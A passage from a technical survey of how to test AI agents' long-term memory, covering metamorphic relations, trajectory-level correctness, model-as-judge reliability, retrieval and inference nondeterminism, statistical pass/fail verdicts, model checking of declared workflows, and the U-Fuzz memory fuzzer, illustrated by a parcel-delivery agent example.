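Li and colleagues compared MemTX with eight other methods on 90 scripted tasks with a shared memory and simulated tools, graded entirely by fixed rules. MemTX came first with four of five language models and statistically tied with the best alternative on the fifth, GPT-5.5. They designed the tasks around the failures that MemTX targets, so the ranking may not hold on other tasks. Their tests of the protocol itself are more useful here. They ran 10,000 random sequences of operations and explored all 5.5 million reachable states of a reduced version of the protocol. One of the rules they checked, that no accepted record may depend on a revoked one, exposed a bug in which aborting a transaction failed to undo everything derived from it. These runs used no language model, so they were ordinary stateful tests.

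MemTX did not catch inferences that agents left undeclared. In one group of tasks, an agent copies private information into a shared summary. MemTX can block the summary if the agent declares the source, but GPT-5.5 copied the text without declaring it, and all five models failed every task in this group under all nine methods. Likewise, if a customer says "I've moved in with my sister", a reference model won't link the customer's address to the sister's unless the tester has written down that dependency. Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by stating every dependency outright in their dialogues. A generator can do something similar by choosing the operation before the wording, which determines the intended meaning, though a reader might still interpret the sentence differently.

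### Comparing two runs

A tester can find errors without knowing the right answer by comparing two related runs. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how their results should compare. For example, the remark about the sister should not change where the delivery agent sends the customer's parcel, so the tester runs the agent's history with and without it. If one parcel goes to York and the other to Leeds, at least one run is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know where the customer lives.

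Four relations suit memory, but each has exceptions.

| Relation | Where it holds | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a question keeps the answer | "Send it to my address" and "Post it to where I live" | During a stay in Hull, "send it to me" and "send it to my home" need different cities |
| An update replaces the old value | After the move, new parcels go to York | "Where did you send my March order?" still needs the answer Leeds |
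| A deletion removes the value | After "Forget my address", the agent has to ask for one | An order already placed for York must still arrive there |
| An unrelated addition changes nothing | The customer's diet doesn't affect the destination | "I'm away all next week" leaves the address unchanged but should delay a box of fresh food |

Because of the exceptions, a program has to check more than the form of an edit before applying a relation. Meng and colleagues' tool, U-Fuzz, applies relations of this kind. They expect deleting an entry to make a question unanswerable only if no other stored entry supports the answer.

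A relation can also hold when the agent is wrong. An agent that sends the parcel to Leeds under both wordings satisfies the first relation, and an agent that remembers nothing satisfies the third. Ding and colleagues saw an extreme case in a small trial that tested seven systems against 15 obligations and looked for faults such as a deleted fact surviving in a summary. The system without memory never leaked anything, but it met none of the obligations. Three systems that stored raw text met the same seven obligations, all concerned with recall. Results also vary by chance. An agent that picks York nine times in ten will disagree with itself in 18% of pairs even when the tester changes nothing, so a single pair proves little.

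The largest of these experiments tested document search, not agent memory. In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) used a system that retrieves a passage and has GPT-5-mini answer from it. They selected 300 questions from each of five datasets, four about financial reports and one, RepLiQA, about invented people and places. The model had to answer each question wrongly without the documents and correctly with them, in all ten trials. They made 11 kinds of change, including typos, irrelevant sentences, new boundaries between passages, and statements that contradicted the answer. They could also apply eight of these to a passage after retrieval, which gave 19 variants per question and 28,500 in total.

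If a change left the evidence intact, the answer had to stay the same. If it altered the evidence, the system had to follow the new information, acknowledge the conflict or decline to answer. The same kind of change can have different effects, since a few garbled sentences are harmless but enough of them destroy a document. Kim and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether the evidence had survived in each variant.

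The system broke the expected relation in 4.9% to 10.2% of variants on average, depending on the dataset and on whether the change came before or after retrieval. Contradictory statements caused the most violations, between 11.5% and 27.6%. Harmless changes caused some too. When asked about an obstacle in a runner's marathon training, the system first correctly named an ankle sprain. After the boundaries between passages shifted, it instead named the difficulty of balancing training with a job. An agent's memory could fail in the same way when someone rebuilds its search index, even if every stored fact stays the same.

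Kim and colleagues also checked the relations against the known right answers. The relations' F1 score, which here combines the share of real failures found with the share of reported failures that were real, was 0.927 on RepLiQA and 1.000 on the financial datasets. The best of four scores from RAGAS, a common evaluation tool, reached 0.570. This comparison favours the relations because every original answer was already correct, so after a harmless change, checking that the answer stayed the same is nearly the same test as checking that it is correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. In ordinary use, where nobody has checked the first answer, the relations would miss every error that appears in both runs.

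### Correctness along the whole path

Suppose the delivery agent overwrites York with Leeds at event 6, and the customer mentions York again before asking for the parcel. The parcel arrives in York, so an oracle that checks only the last step reports no error. Any parcel requested between the overwrite and that message would have gone to Leeds.

Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, argue that correctness is therefore a property of the whole sequence of memory states, which they call the state trajectory. A memory may contain both "deadline: March 15" and "deadline updated: April 20". Each accurately records what the user said at the time, so checking either one alone reveals no error. The error appears when a later query returns March. Orogat and Mansour write the state at time t as M_t = (D_t, S_t, P_t), where D_t is the content, S_t the links between facts and P_t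 the policies for changing them. They call this scheme Governed Evolving Memory, and a memory that follows it must meet six conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| C1, query soundness | Queries return the latest active value, and older ones only when asked for history | Compare the answer or tool argument with the reference model |
| C2, transition soundness | Every change follows the policies, and no revision leaves an outdated value in use as current | Repeat the C1 check after every step |
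| C3, dependency consistency | A change to one fact triggers a review of the facts that depend on it | Change one fact and query the others on a list of dependents |
| C4, provenance preservation | Updating and forgetting keep the record of where each reachable fact came from | Follow the source links in the store |
| C5, bounded active state | Active memory stays under a set limit, and archived content stays recoverable | Count active entries and fetch archived ones |
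| C6, retrieval-induced adaptation | Each use of a fact makes the system less likely to forget it | Read the fact's importance score before and after a query |

Orogat and Mansour note that testing C2, C3 and C5 requires the correct values, dependencies and memory size throughout a history, and that no existing benchmark supplies all three. A generated test can supply much of this. The reference model holds the correct value after every event, which is enough to check C1 and the part of C2 about outdated values. A program can count entries for C5. A check of C3 covers only the dependencies the tester has listed. C4 and C6 can be checked only if the store exposes its source links and importance scores, and many stores don't.

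C6 is also doubtful as a condition of correctness. A memory that always returned the right fact would fail it if reading left the importance scores unchanged. In a system that does satisfy C6, the tester's questions alter the memory, so each check has to run on a copy. C4 and C5 are hard to reconcile with deletion, because a customer who says "Forget my address" doesn't want it to stay recoverable in an archive. Orogat and Mansour list provable erasure as an open problem. They describe their arguments against conventional databases as structural claims, not theorems, but their prototype, MemState, shows that the kind of system they propose can be built. In Li and colleagues' comparison, MemState completed between 33% and 41% of the 90 tasks, the fewest of the nine methods, though many of those tasks involve permissions, which MemState doesn't model.

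### Rules that a program extracts

Someone has to write the rules for a reference model or a relation. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work for customer-service agents at an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. These agents use tools and change a database, but they have no long-term memory and every run starts from a reset environment.

A language model first collects business rules from the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and general knowledge of the trade. It then splits them into specifications of the form "*Given* some starting conditions, *when* the user makes a request, *then* the agent must or must not do something." For the delivery agent, a specification might be "*Given* a customer who has moved from Leeds to York, *when* they ask for a parcel, *then* the agent must set the destination to York."

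Human reviewers judged 88.0% of the 551 specifications correct, including all of those from tool definitions but only 80.6% of those from general knowledge. Designers tend to leave memory rules such as "use the latest address" unwritten, so these rules would probably come from general knowledge, the least reliable source.

AgenTest then sets up a database in which the conditions hold and has a simulated user make the request. It sets its checks before the run begins. Code checks tool arguments, database states and the order of calls. A language model checks conditions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the user agreed to a change, and must support its judgment with quotations. Code confirms that the quoted words occur in the record. A check without valid quotations stays undecided. When the simulated user behaved normally, code handled 492 of the 579 checks.

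Human reviewers confirmed that the agents violated 89 specifications when running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 121 when running on Qwen-3.8-Flash. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the reviewers upheld 161 of the 195 reported violations, a precision of 82.6%. They disagreed with the automatic oracle on 36 of 1,512 runs, and 34 of those were false alarms, so the oracle missed very few violations that the reviewers could find. Under the same review, a competing tool that uses a language model to judge each conversation had a precision of 46.5%. The two tools ran different tests, so the difference in judging may not explain the whole gap.

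About 60% of the failing runs could not be recognized as failures from the final database. Some left it unchanged, and others ended with a result that a correct run could also have produced, such as a valid booking change that the customer had not yet approved. This limits *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which compares two agent runs by their end states so that differences in wording don't count. For the delivery agent, the record of retrieved notes and tool calls would show that the agent tried to use Leeds, even if the customer corrected it in time.

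### How far to trust a model as judge

How reliable a language-model judge is depends heavily on the question. Kim and colleagues asked their judge whether two short answers meant the same thing and whether a change had preserved the evidence. On 100 pairs from RepLiQA, the judge agreed with each of two human annotators 93% to 95% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.68 and 0.77. In seven of eight disputed cases, the judge accepted two answers as equivalent and the annotators did not, as with "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023". A judge this lenient could accept "York" in place of a full street address. Only 4% of the sampled pairs were violations, so the agreement figures are weak evidence of how many real failures the judge would catch.

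Fan and colleagues asked judges a harder question, whether an agent had failed because it used an outdated version of a fact. Two passes of judging agreed at κ = 0.67, but agreement with a judge from another model family was only 0.37. A model can repeat its own mistakes, so agreement between its repeated judgments is weak evidence that they are accurate. Kim and colleagues' judge gave the same verdict all five times in 94 of 100 cases, which rules out much random variation but not a bias common to all five runs.

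False alarms also add up in large test runs. *RAG-TESTER* (2026), another system for testing document search, reported 21,633 failures in 72,000 tests, using a judge with a precision of 80.6%. If that precision holds throughout, about 4,200 of the reports are wrong. The share of false reports grows as failures become rarer. If an agent fails in 5% of runs, and a judge catches every failure but also rejects 5% of correct runs, nearly half of the judge's reports will be false.

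For the delivery agent, the tester can check the destination with an exact comparison and use the judge only for narrow questions, such as whether a reply asked the customer to choose between two addresses. To measure the judge's error rate, people should label a sample that deliberately includes many failures, since a random sample from a mostly reliable agent will contain too few.

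## When the same history gives different results

When a conventional stateful test fails, the tester expects it to fail again from the same starting state, but a failed test of an agent often passes when rerun. Suppose a tester runs the eight events of the parcel example ten times, each from an empty memory, and the delivery agent ships to York seven times and to Leeds three times. Even with a perfect oracle, no single run can show how reliably the agent handles this history. The tester has to find out what varies between runs and how often the agent sends the parcel to the wrong city.

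### How the York note drops out of the results

People call similarity search nondeterministic for several reasons, which need different remedies. One reason is real variation between runs with the same notes and request. An exact search compares the request with every entry, but large stores often use approximate search, which is faster because it examines only some of them. HNSW, a common method, links each entry to some of its near neighbours and follows these links towards the request. The links depend on random choices and on the order in which entries arrive, so two indexes of the same notes can differ, and a search of one may miss the York note. Rounding differences in parallel arithmetic can also swap two notes with nearly equal scores, and a provider may update its embedding model between runs.

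In other cases the search is repeatable but sensitive to small changes. The remark about the sister adds a second Leeds note, and if k is 2, that can push the York note out of the results on every run. Rewording "Send it to my address" as "Post it to where I live" can change the ranking just as consistently.

Results can also depend on the date. For the customer who is staying in Hull until Friday, the correct city is different on Thursday and Saturday, even with the same notes. A system that favours recent notes may also rank those notes differently a month later.

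Two remedies are exact search and freezing the index, which means keeping one built index and its stored embeddings unchanged.

| Cause | Does exact search remove it? | Does freezing the index remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rebuilt approximate index has different links | Yes | Yes |
| Rounding swaps two nearly tied notes | No | No |
| The provider changes the embedding model | No | No, because new requests still get different embeddings |
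| A new note pushes out an old one | No | Yes, but the agent can't learn anything new |
| The customer words the request differently | No | No |
| The date changes | No | No; the tester has to fix the clock |

Exact search is practical for the delivery agent if each customer has only a few hundred notes, but a store with millions of entries may need approximate search.

### Measurements of retrieval

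In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) tested whether document retrieval is reproducible, without an agent. With fixed random seeds and the same stored embeddings, they built each type of index in the search library FAISS five times. All five builds returned identical results in the same order, whether the search was exact or approximate. Searching on a graphics processor or across four machines made no difference. The three embedding models they tried also produced identical embeddings in five runs at the same numerical precision.

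Adding documents did change the results. Wang and colleagues ran 100 queries on about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more and ran the queries again. On average, about 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out, and the rest kept their order. This change reflects sensitivity to the added documents rather than random variation. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so if they resembled the old ones, an exact search would have dropped about the same share of its original top 50.

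Changing the embedding model had a larger effect. On 5,000 documents with exact search, any two of the three models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. An unannounced model update could therefore change what an agent retrieves even if its notes stay the same.

In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) found that embedding search can return different documents when the same query is repeated. They generated 1,060 synthetic documents from ten templates and 106 invented services, then ran each of 50 queries 20 times with three methods. Tag selection and BM25, a standard keyword ranking, both returned the same documents every time. Embedding search with HNSW, which returned the top three documents, gave varying results on 40 of the 50 queries. Its agreement between runs, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of documents in both result sets divided by the number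 in either), averaged 0.611 across the queries and 0.210 on the worst one.

Their settings made variation more likely. They rebuilt the index after every five repetitions, inserting the documents in a new random order, and alternated between the builds. The search kept very few candidates at a time, only four, and the templates probably produced many near-ties. Sulpovar has a financial interest in the company that owns ContextNest, whose tag selection was one of the two stable methods.

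The two experiments are compatible because Wang and colleagues kept the seeds fixed, while Sulpovar and colleagues deliberately changed the index. The worst score suggests the variation came from rebuilding the index. Twenty repetitions form 190 pairs. If each of four builds ran five times and always returned the same documents, 40 pairs would match perfectly. If, in addition, no two builds shared any documents, the average similarity would be 40/190, or about 0.21.

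Insertion order matters less when the search is more thorough. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) compared HNSW indexes that received the same data in file order and in random order. On one dataset, random order improved accuracy by 3.71 percentage points at a search setting of 25 and by 0.83 points at 520. On another, it made almost no difference. These figures measure accuracy and the ContextNest scores measure overlap, so they can't be compared directly. According to *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024), order matters particularly when entries that arrive together also have similar content. This can easily happen with an agent's notes, since a customer who moves house may mention it several times in one week.

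### Variation in the model's output and in what it stores

Even if retrieval is perfectly stable, the language model's output can vary. Many testers set the model's temperature to 0 so that it always picks the most probable next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

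In one test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same prompt produced 80 distinct completions in 1,000 runs. With replacement code that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs also varied with the type and number of graphics processors, though this variation almost disappeared at higher numerical precision.

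The delivery agent calls a model when it stores the York address, when it processes the remark about the sister and when it ships the parcel. If the model produces a different token in the first call, the agent can store a different note in memory, which then affects every later session.

Total scores often vary little between runs. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) reran four memory systems five times on ten simulated histories, including the storage step. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was at most 2 percentage points, but it reached 15 points for one system on questions about how a fact had changed. *SubtleMemory* (2026) reran six systems on two histories, also including storage, and their scores changed by 0.85 points on average. *MemCode* (2026) ran another memory system six times on LoCoMo at temperature 0, and accuracy ranged only from 77.9% to 78.7%.

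The total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when individual answers change. Between the first two MemCode runs, the number of correct answers fell from 1,200 to 1,199 out of 1,540. Accuracy dropped on questions about time and rose in two other categories, so some answers must have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A tester therefore can't tell from the total whether the results for a particular history are stable.

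*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested tasks closer to the parcel example. A simulated retail-support agent had to act on refund amounts and addresses that customers had revised. With GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 0 and embedding retrieval, the agent succeeded in 45%, 90% and 75% of cases under three random seeds, a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The seeds may have changed the generated tasks, so some of this spread may not be run-to-run variation. With the same seeds, the standard deviation was 8 points for a store that overwrites old facts and 3 points for a summary that the model rewrites after each session. Both designs usually leave the model with one current value instead of two conflicting ones.

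### From a pass or fail to a failure rate

Repeating a test gives an estimate of its failure rate, the probability that it fails from a given starting state. The choice of starting state can change the answer completely. Suppose the model fails to store York in 30% of runs and everything afterwards is stable. From an empty memory, the failure rate is 0.3. From a snapshot just before event 8, it is either 0 or 1, depending on which memory the tester saved. (If a snapshot also restores the state of a random-number generator, repeated runs may not be independent samples.)

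If each run fails independently with probability f, the probability that all n runs pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.3, a single run passes 70% of the time. Eight runs all pass 5.8% of the time, so the tester needs nine for at least a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

| Failure rate | Chance that one run misses the failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5 |
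| 0.3 | 70% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 299 |

Clean runs put an upper limit on the failure rate but never show that it is zero. After 60 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate f is about 0.049, the solution to (1 − f)⁶⁰ = 0.05. For n clean runs, the limit is roughly 3/n. After a repair, nine clean runs would happen only 4% of the time if the bug still had a failure rate of 0.3, but 39% of the time if the repair had merely reduced the rate to 0.1.

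Repeating every history nine times is an inefficient way to look for failures. If every history fails in 30% of its runs, a tester who runs 900 different histories once each will see about 270 fail, while one who runs 100 histories nine times each will see about 96 fail at least once. Running each generated history once, then repeating the ones that fail and the ones whose failure would do the most harm, is usually better. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) gives some experimental support for varying the histories. For an agent that learned to manage its memory while playing ALFWorld, changing the order of tasks produced a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 from the model's random sampling.

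The number of repetitions needed also depends on the task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) separated differences between tasks from inconsistency on the same task. On GAIA, a benchmark for tool-using agents without long-term memory, differences between tasks accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation, depending on the model. The estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per task for structured tasks and after at least 32 for complex reasoning.

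### AgentAssay's statistical verdicts

A tester also needs a rule for turning these estimates into a decision. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes one with three possible verdicts. The tester chooses a required pass rate θ, runs the test n times and calculates the observed pass rate p̂. A Wilson confidence interval then gives a range of plausible values for the true pass rate:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

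For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The verdict is PASS if the whole interval is at or above θ, FAIL if the whole interval is below θ, and INCONCLUSIVE if θ falls inside it.

Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. After 50 runs the lower end of the interval is about 79%, and after 100 it is about 83%, so both verdicts are INCONCLUSIVE. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, and the verdict becomes PASS. Even an agent that never fails needs 73 runs to pass at a requirement of 95% and 381 at 99%.

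AgentAssay has a separate rule for comparing a new version of an agent with an old one. The verdict is FAIL only if the drop in pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as δ, a minimum chosen by the tester. The verdict is PASS only if there is no significant drop and there are enough runs to detect a drop of δ with high probability. Otherwise the result is INCONCLUSIVE. Bhardwaj's formula requires 215 runs of each version to detect a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% probability, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

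A sequential test updates a score after every run, so it can stop earlier. If the tester wants to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, each pass changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, and each failure by ln(0.2/0.1), or +0.693. With the same false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing the drop, the test ends with a PASS when the score reaches −2.25 and a FAIL when it reaches +2.89. Twenty passes or five failures in a row are enough to stop the test, while mixed results take longer to reach either limit.

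Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 runs of five language models on simulated shopping, customer-support and coding tasks, without long-term memory. In the comparison of testing methods, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, instead of the fixed 100. But every model passed every run, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would catch a real drop in pass rate. Another method detected changes in features such as response length and the pattern of steps in 86% of cases. Such changes may be harmless, and an agent that replaces York with Leeds in an otherwise identical run might not change any of these features.

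These calculations assume that runs are independent, but persistent memory can easily make one run affect the next. If the delivery agent stores a note that it shipped a parcel to Leeds, the next run may retrieve that note and repeat the mistake. The tester therefore has to restore the memory, the orders database and any other changed state before each run. Bhardwaj also warns that providers may cache responses to identical requests or update the model partway through a test. With caching, 60 clean runs could provide little more evidence than one.

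### Fixing the retrieval or testing the distribution

A tester can remove this variation or measure it. Deterministic retrieval makes debugging easier, because a request that fails to retrieve the York note will fail every time. It requires a fixed embedding model, a consistent rule for breaking ties, and either exact search or a fixed index. Exact search becomes slow on very large stores, and keeping the embedding model fixed rules out upgrading to a better one.

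Repeatable retrieval can still be wrong. In another ContextNest experiment, a keyword search over current and archived documents returned an outdated standard for error messages, and the model confidently answered from it. Good retrieval also doesn't ensure that the model uses the retrieved information. In Mishra and Mishra's initial tests with embedding retrieval, the notes shown to the agent included the latest value of a revised fact in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30.

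Testers who run their own models can make the model deterministic as well. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an option for this in SGLang, a program for serving language models. Deterministic output can make a shared server much slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a server handling 11 requests at once produced 931 tokens per second normally, but only 415 when one of the requests needed deterministic output. Users of hosted models usually don't have this choice. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time.

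A fully deterministic test also shows only one of the outcomes that customers may see. If the deployed agent ships to Leeds in 30% of runs, a fixed test environment may reproduce only a run that ships to York. Repeating the test n times can estimate that 30%, but it takes more compute and provides little information about failures much rarer than one in n. It also covers only the conditions that the tester varies. A thousand runs on the same day with the same index won't reveal that a rebuilt index misses the York note or that a note expires the next day.

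For the delivery agent, a sensible compromise is to search each customer's notes exactly, hold the clock and the embedding model fixed, and use the repeated runs to test the language model's decisions. If the deployed system uses an approximate index, the tester can build the index in several insertion orders and compare the top k results from each build with those from exact search. This needs no model calls if the embeddings are stored, so it can cover thousands of requests with little compute.

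## Exploring histories and memory states

Repeating a test shows how often an agent fails on one history, but testers still have to find the histories worth repeating. The eight events in the parcel example have 40,320 possible orders, and rewording messages or dropping events creates more histories. With a small conventional program, testers don't have to run every order, because many orders lead to the same few states.

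### A search through every state

Explicit-state model checking explores a system one state at a time. *Explicit-State Model Checking* (Holzmann, 2018) describes the basic loop, which keeps a set of open states, reached but not yet explored, and a set of visited states, which includes every state reached so far.

1. Take a state from the open set.
2. Check it against the rules.
3. Try every possible action from it.
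4. Add each resulting state to both sets, unless the visited set already contains it.

The search ends when the open set is empty.

Suppose the delivery agent were a simple program that stored only the customer's address (none, Leeds or York) and whether the customer had mentioned a sister, and that it accepted four actions: give the Leeds address, give the York address, mention the sister and request a parcel. There are 65,536 sequences of eight actions but only six states, so the loop has 24 combinations of state and action to try. These cover sequences of every length, because longer sequences only revisit the same six states.

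Suppose the remark about the sister replaces a stored York address with Leeds. If the loop also tracks the latest address that the customer gave, it can compare that address with the stored one at every state. A breadth-first search, which takes open states in the order it found them, reports the shortest failing sequence, in which the customer gives the York address and then mentions the sister. A depth-first search takes the newest state first. It has to store less information to report a failing sequence, but the sequence may be longer.

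The loop can finish only if the number of states is small enough to search. Holzmann gives the example of two processes that each only increment a 32-bit counter. Together they have more than 10¹⁹ states, most of which don't affect any rule a tester would want to check.

### What a memory agent can supply

*DiVM* (2017) describes a virtual machine designed for this kind of search. The machine computes the state that follows each instruction, and a model checker can store any state in a hash table and later reset the machine to it. In general, such a search needs a list of actions, a list of outcomes for each action, an efficient way to return to earlier states and a way to recognize visited states. A memory agent only partly meets each of these needs.

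Nobody can list all the actions, because a customer can write anything. A tester can choose a few operations and a few wordings for each, an example of what Holzmann calls a restriction. Any failure in the restricted system is also a failure of the full one, but a search that finds no failures does not show whether the agent would fail on the wordings the tester left out.

The outcomes are even harder to cover, because a model checker can list the orders in which competing processes might run but can only sample what a language model might write. An outcome with a 1% chance takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing, so sampling all 24 combinations above that thoroughly would take 7,176 runs. Alternatively, the tester can replace the model with a stand-in that may choose any operation from a fixed list, such as Mem0's ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP. This list is short and complete, but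 the stand-in may delete the York note for no reason, so every rule about remembering an address will fail. The approach suits rules that ordinary code enforces whatever the model does. Li and colleagues could search their reduced MemTX protocol exhaustively because they were checking rules of this kind.

To try a second action from the same state, the tester has to return to it. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), agents that have to relaunch a tool from a saved file either try fewer alternatives or use much more time and memory. Faster snapshots can reduce this overhead.

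Recognizing visited states is the most serious problem. With exact comparison, the loop would treat almost every memory as new, while a coarse label such as "York" can make it skip the state that contains the bug. Users of conventional model checkers sometimes accept skipped states too. SPIN, a widely used model checker, can save memory by storing a single bit for each state, at a position computed from the state's contents. Occasionally two states share a bit, and SPIN skips one of them. These collisions are close to random, so another search with a different formula will probably avoid them, whereas a label that merges the wrong states hides the same bug in every search that uses it.

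*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reviewed 38 studies and found no method that gives reliable guarantees for large agent systems without sacrificing something else, such as the intended meaning of a rule or the agent's usefulness.

### Proofs about a declared workflow

Many agents do have one small, finite part, the workflow that a developer declares in code. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks this workflow without running the agent. The tool reads workflows written in four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and converts each into a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the edges are the permitted moves between them.

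Agentproof checks for six kinds of structural problem, including exits the workflow can't reach, steps with nothing after them and loops with no way out. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. A runtime test finds the missing connection only if it includes a normal-priority email, but Agentproof finds it at once and reports the path that leads to the dead end.

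To check rules about the order of steps, Agentproof runs the same search loop on pairs, each combining a graph node with the state of a small automaton that tracks the rule. A graph with 12 nodes and an automaton with two states form at most 24 pairs. For the rule that a human must review each drafted email, the automaton has three states: idle, waiting for a review, and violated. By the published definition, it reaches "violated" only if a second draft appears before the review. A workflow that drafts one email and stops without a review would therefore pass, which is probably not what a developer wants.

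Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with representative defects included. It found structural defects in five and a missing human approval step in ten, though some of those ten were low-risk and arguably didn't need one. Because of how the workflows were chosen, these counts don't indicate how common such defects are in practice. In one workflow, Agentproof also found a missing review that ten random runs had not revealed. Checking the structure of a graph with 5,000 nodes took about 0.1 seconds.

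The delivery agent's workflow might be to read the message, search the memory, choose a destination, call the courier and stop. Like an automaton built from tool names, a graph of this workflow has the same path for York and Leeds, so no check of the graph can distinguish them. The graph also covers only one run at a time, so it has no edge from a note saved in March to a purchase in June. Even a proof about the graph itself depends on Agentproof extracting the right graph and on the workflow not changing while the agent runs. For LangGraph, Agentproof recognizes a human step by looking for "human" in its name. It may also raise false alarms about paths that the agent never takes, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how many.

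A graph proof can still guarantee that a workflow includes a safeguard against memory errors. Suppose the developer adds a step, marked as a human step, in which the customer confirms the destination. Agentproof can remove all human steps from the graph and check whether the workflow can still reach the courier call. If it can't, every declared path to a shipment passes through a confirmation, whatever the agent remembers, and the customer has a chance to notice "Leeds".

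### Random and guided search

To find errors in the memory itself, the tester has to run the agent. *Technical Report* (2025), on checking part of the Ethereum blockchain's specification, describes a search in which the checker picks one possible action at each step instead of trying them all. This search is incomplete, but it can explore deep states more efficiently than an exhaustive search, and any failure it finds is just as valid. Like the Hypothesis test of a small database, it needs only a known starting point, some operations and an oracle, so it also works for a memory agent.

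In a purely random search, many runs repeat behaviour that earlier runs already produced. A fuzzer, a program that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs, can do better by keeping the inputs that cause new behaviour and changing them further. For a conventional program, new behaviour often means running a line of code that hasn't run before. New lines of code are a weak signal for the delivery agent, because the same code runs whether the agent retrieves the York note or the Leeds note.

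### How U-Fuzz searches

Meng and colleagues instead base the search in U-Fuzz on which notes a memory system retrieves. U-Fuzz starts from a seed, which is a snapshot of a memory built up through ordinary conversation, paired with a question about something in it. For the delivery agent, a seed might be the memory after event 6 with the question "Where do I live?" Each seed also has a reference, which lists the right answer, the notes that support it and any notes that a later update or deletion has made invalid. The search never uses the reference.

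U-Fuzz then changes either the question or the memory in each step, never both, so the tester knows which change led to any difference in behaviour. It can make six kinds of change.

| What changes | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The question's wording | "Which city is my home in?" | The answer is still York |
| The question's subject | "Where does my sister live?" | The answer is now Leeds |
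| The question, to one that the memory can't answer | "Where does my brother live?" | The agent doesn't name a city |
| A stored fact | The customer moves to Hull | The Hull note ranks above the York note |
| A deleted fact | The system removes the York note | The system no longer retrieves or uses it |
| An unrelated fact | The sister takes up skiing | The answer is still York |

Before running a changed test, U-Fuzz checks that the change is valid. If it has reworded a question, it extracts the person, attribute and time period again and checks that all three match the original. If it has changed the memory, it inspects the store or the store's log rather than asking the agent whether it remembers the new fact, because the agent's answer would depend on the behaviour under test. Questions that the memory can't answer are always about invented or private facts, since the model might have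 learned public ones in training.

The original and the changed test each run on their own copy of the snapshot, so one run's memory writes can't affect the other. If the system can't copy its memory, U-Fuzz replays the conversation in a separate session. The model may store different notes the second time, so a tester using replay should rerun each reported failure several times before attributing it to the change.

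U-Fuzz keeps a changed test as a seed for the next round if the test retrieves a note that no earlier test in the round has retrieved, or if its list of top-k notes is new. The same notes in a new order count as a new list. Because kept tests become seeds, several changes can accumulate over successive rounds. The list serves the same purpose as the visited set, but it identifies new behaviour for one question without requiring a check of whether two whole memories are the same.

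If more tests qualify than the budget allows, U-Fuzz ranks them. For a reworded question, the score is

s = (C + N + D) / 3

C is the share of retrieved notes that are new in this round. N is 1 if the ordered list is new and 0 otherwise. D measures how much the list differs from the original, with more weight on the top positions. If a rewording swaps the top two of three notes, D is 0.10. If the York note, originally first, drops out of the list and the other two move up, D is about 0.42. For the other five kinds of change, the score is the average of C and N. The score does not depend on whether a test failed.

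### What U-Fuzz found

Meng and colleagues tested four real memory systems: Mem0, A-Mem, MemOS and Graphiti, the graph engine behind Zep. The systems answered questions about histories from LoCoMo and LongMemEval and took no actions. Each search method had the same seeds and 8,000 runs on LoCoMo. The table gives the average number of distinct failures over three repetitions.

| Search method | Mem0 | A-Mem | Graphiti | MemOS |
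|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 12.7 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| A language model creates and selects tests | 22.0 | 29.7 | 27.3 | 26.0 |
| A language model predicts which tests will fail | 23.3 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| Guided only by newly reached notes | 27.7 | 31.3 | 30.3 | 30.0 |
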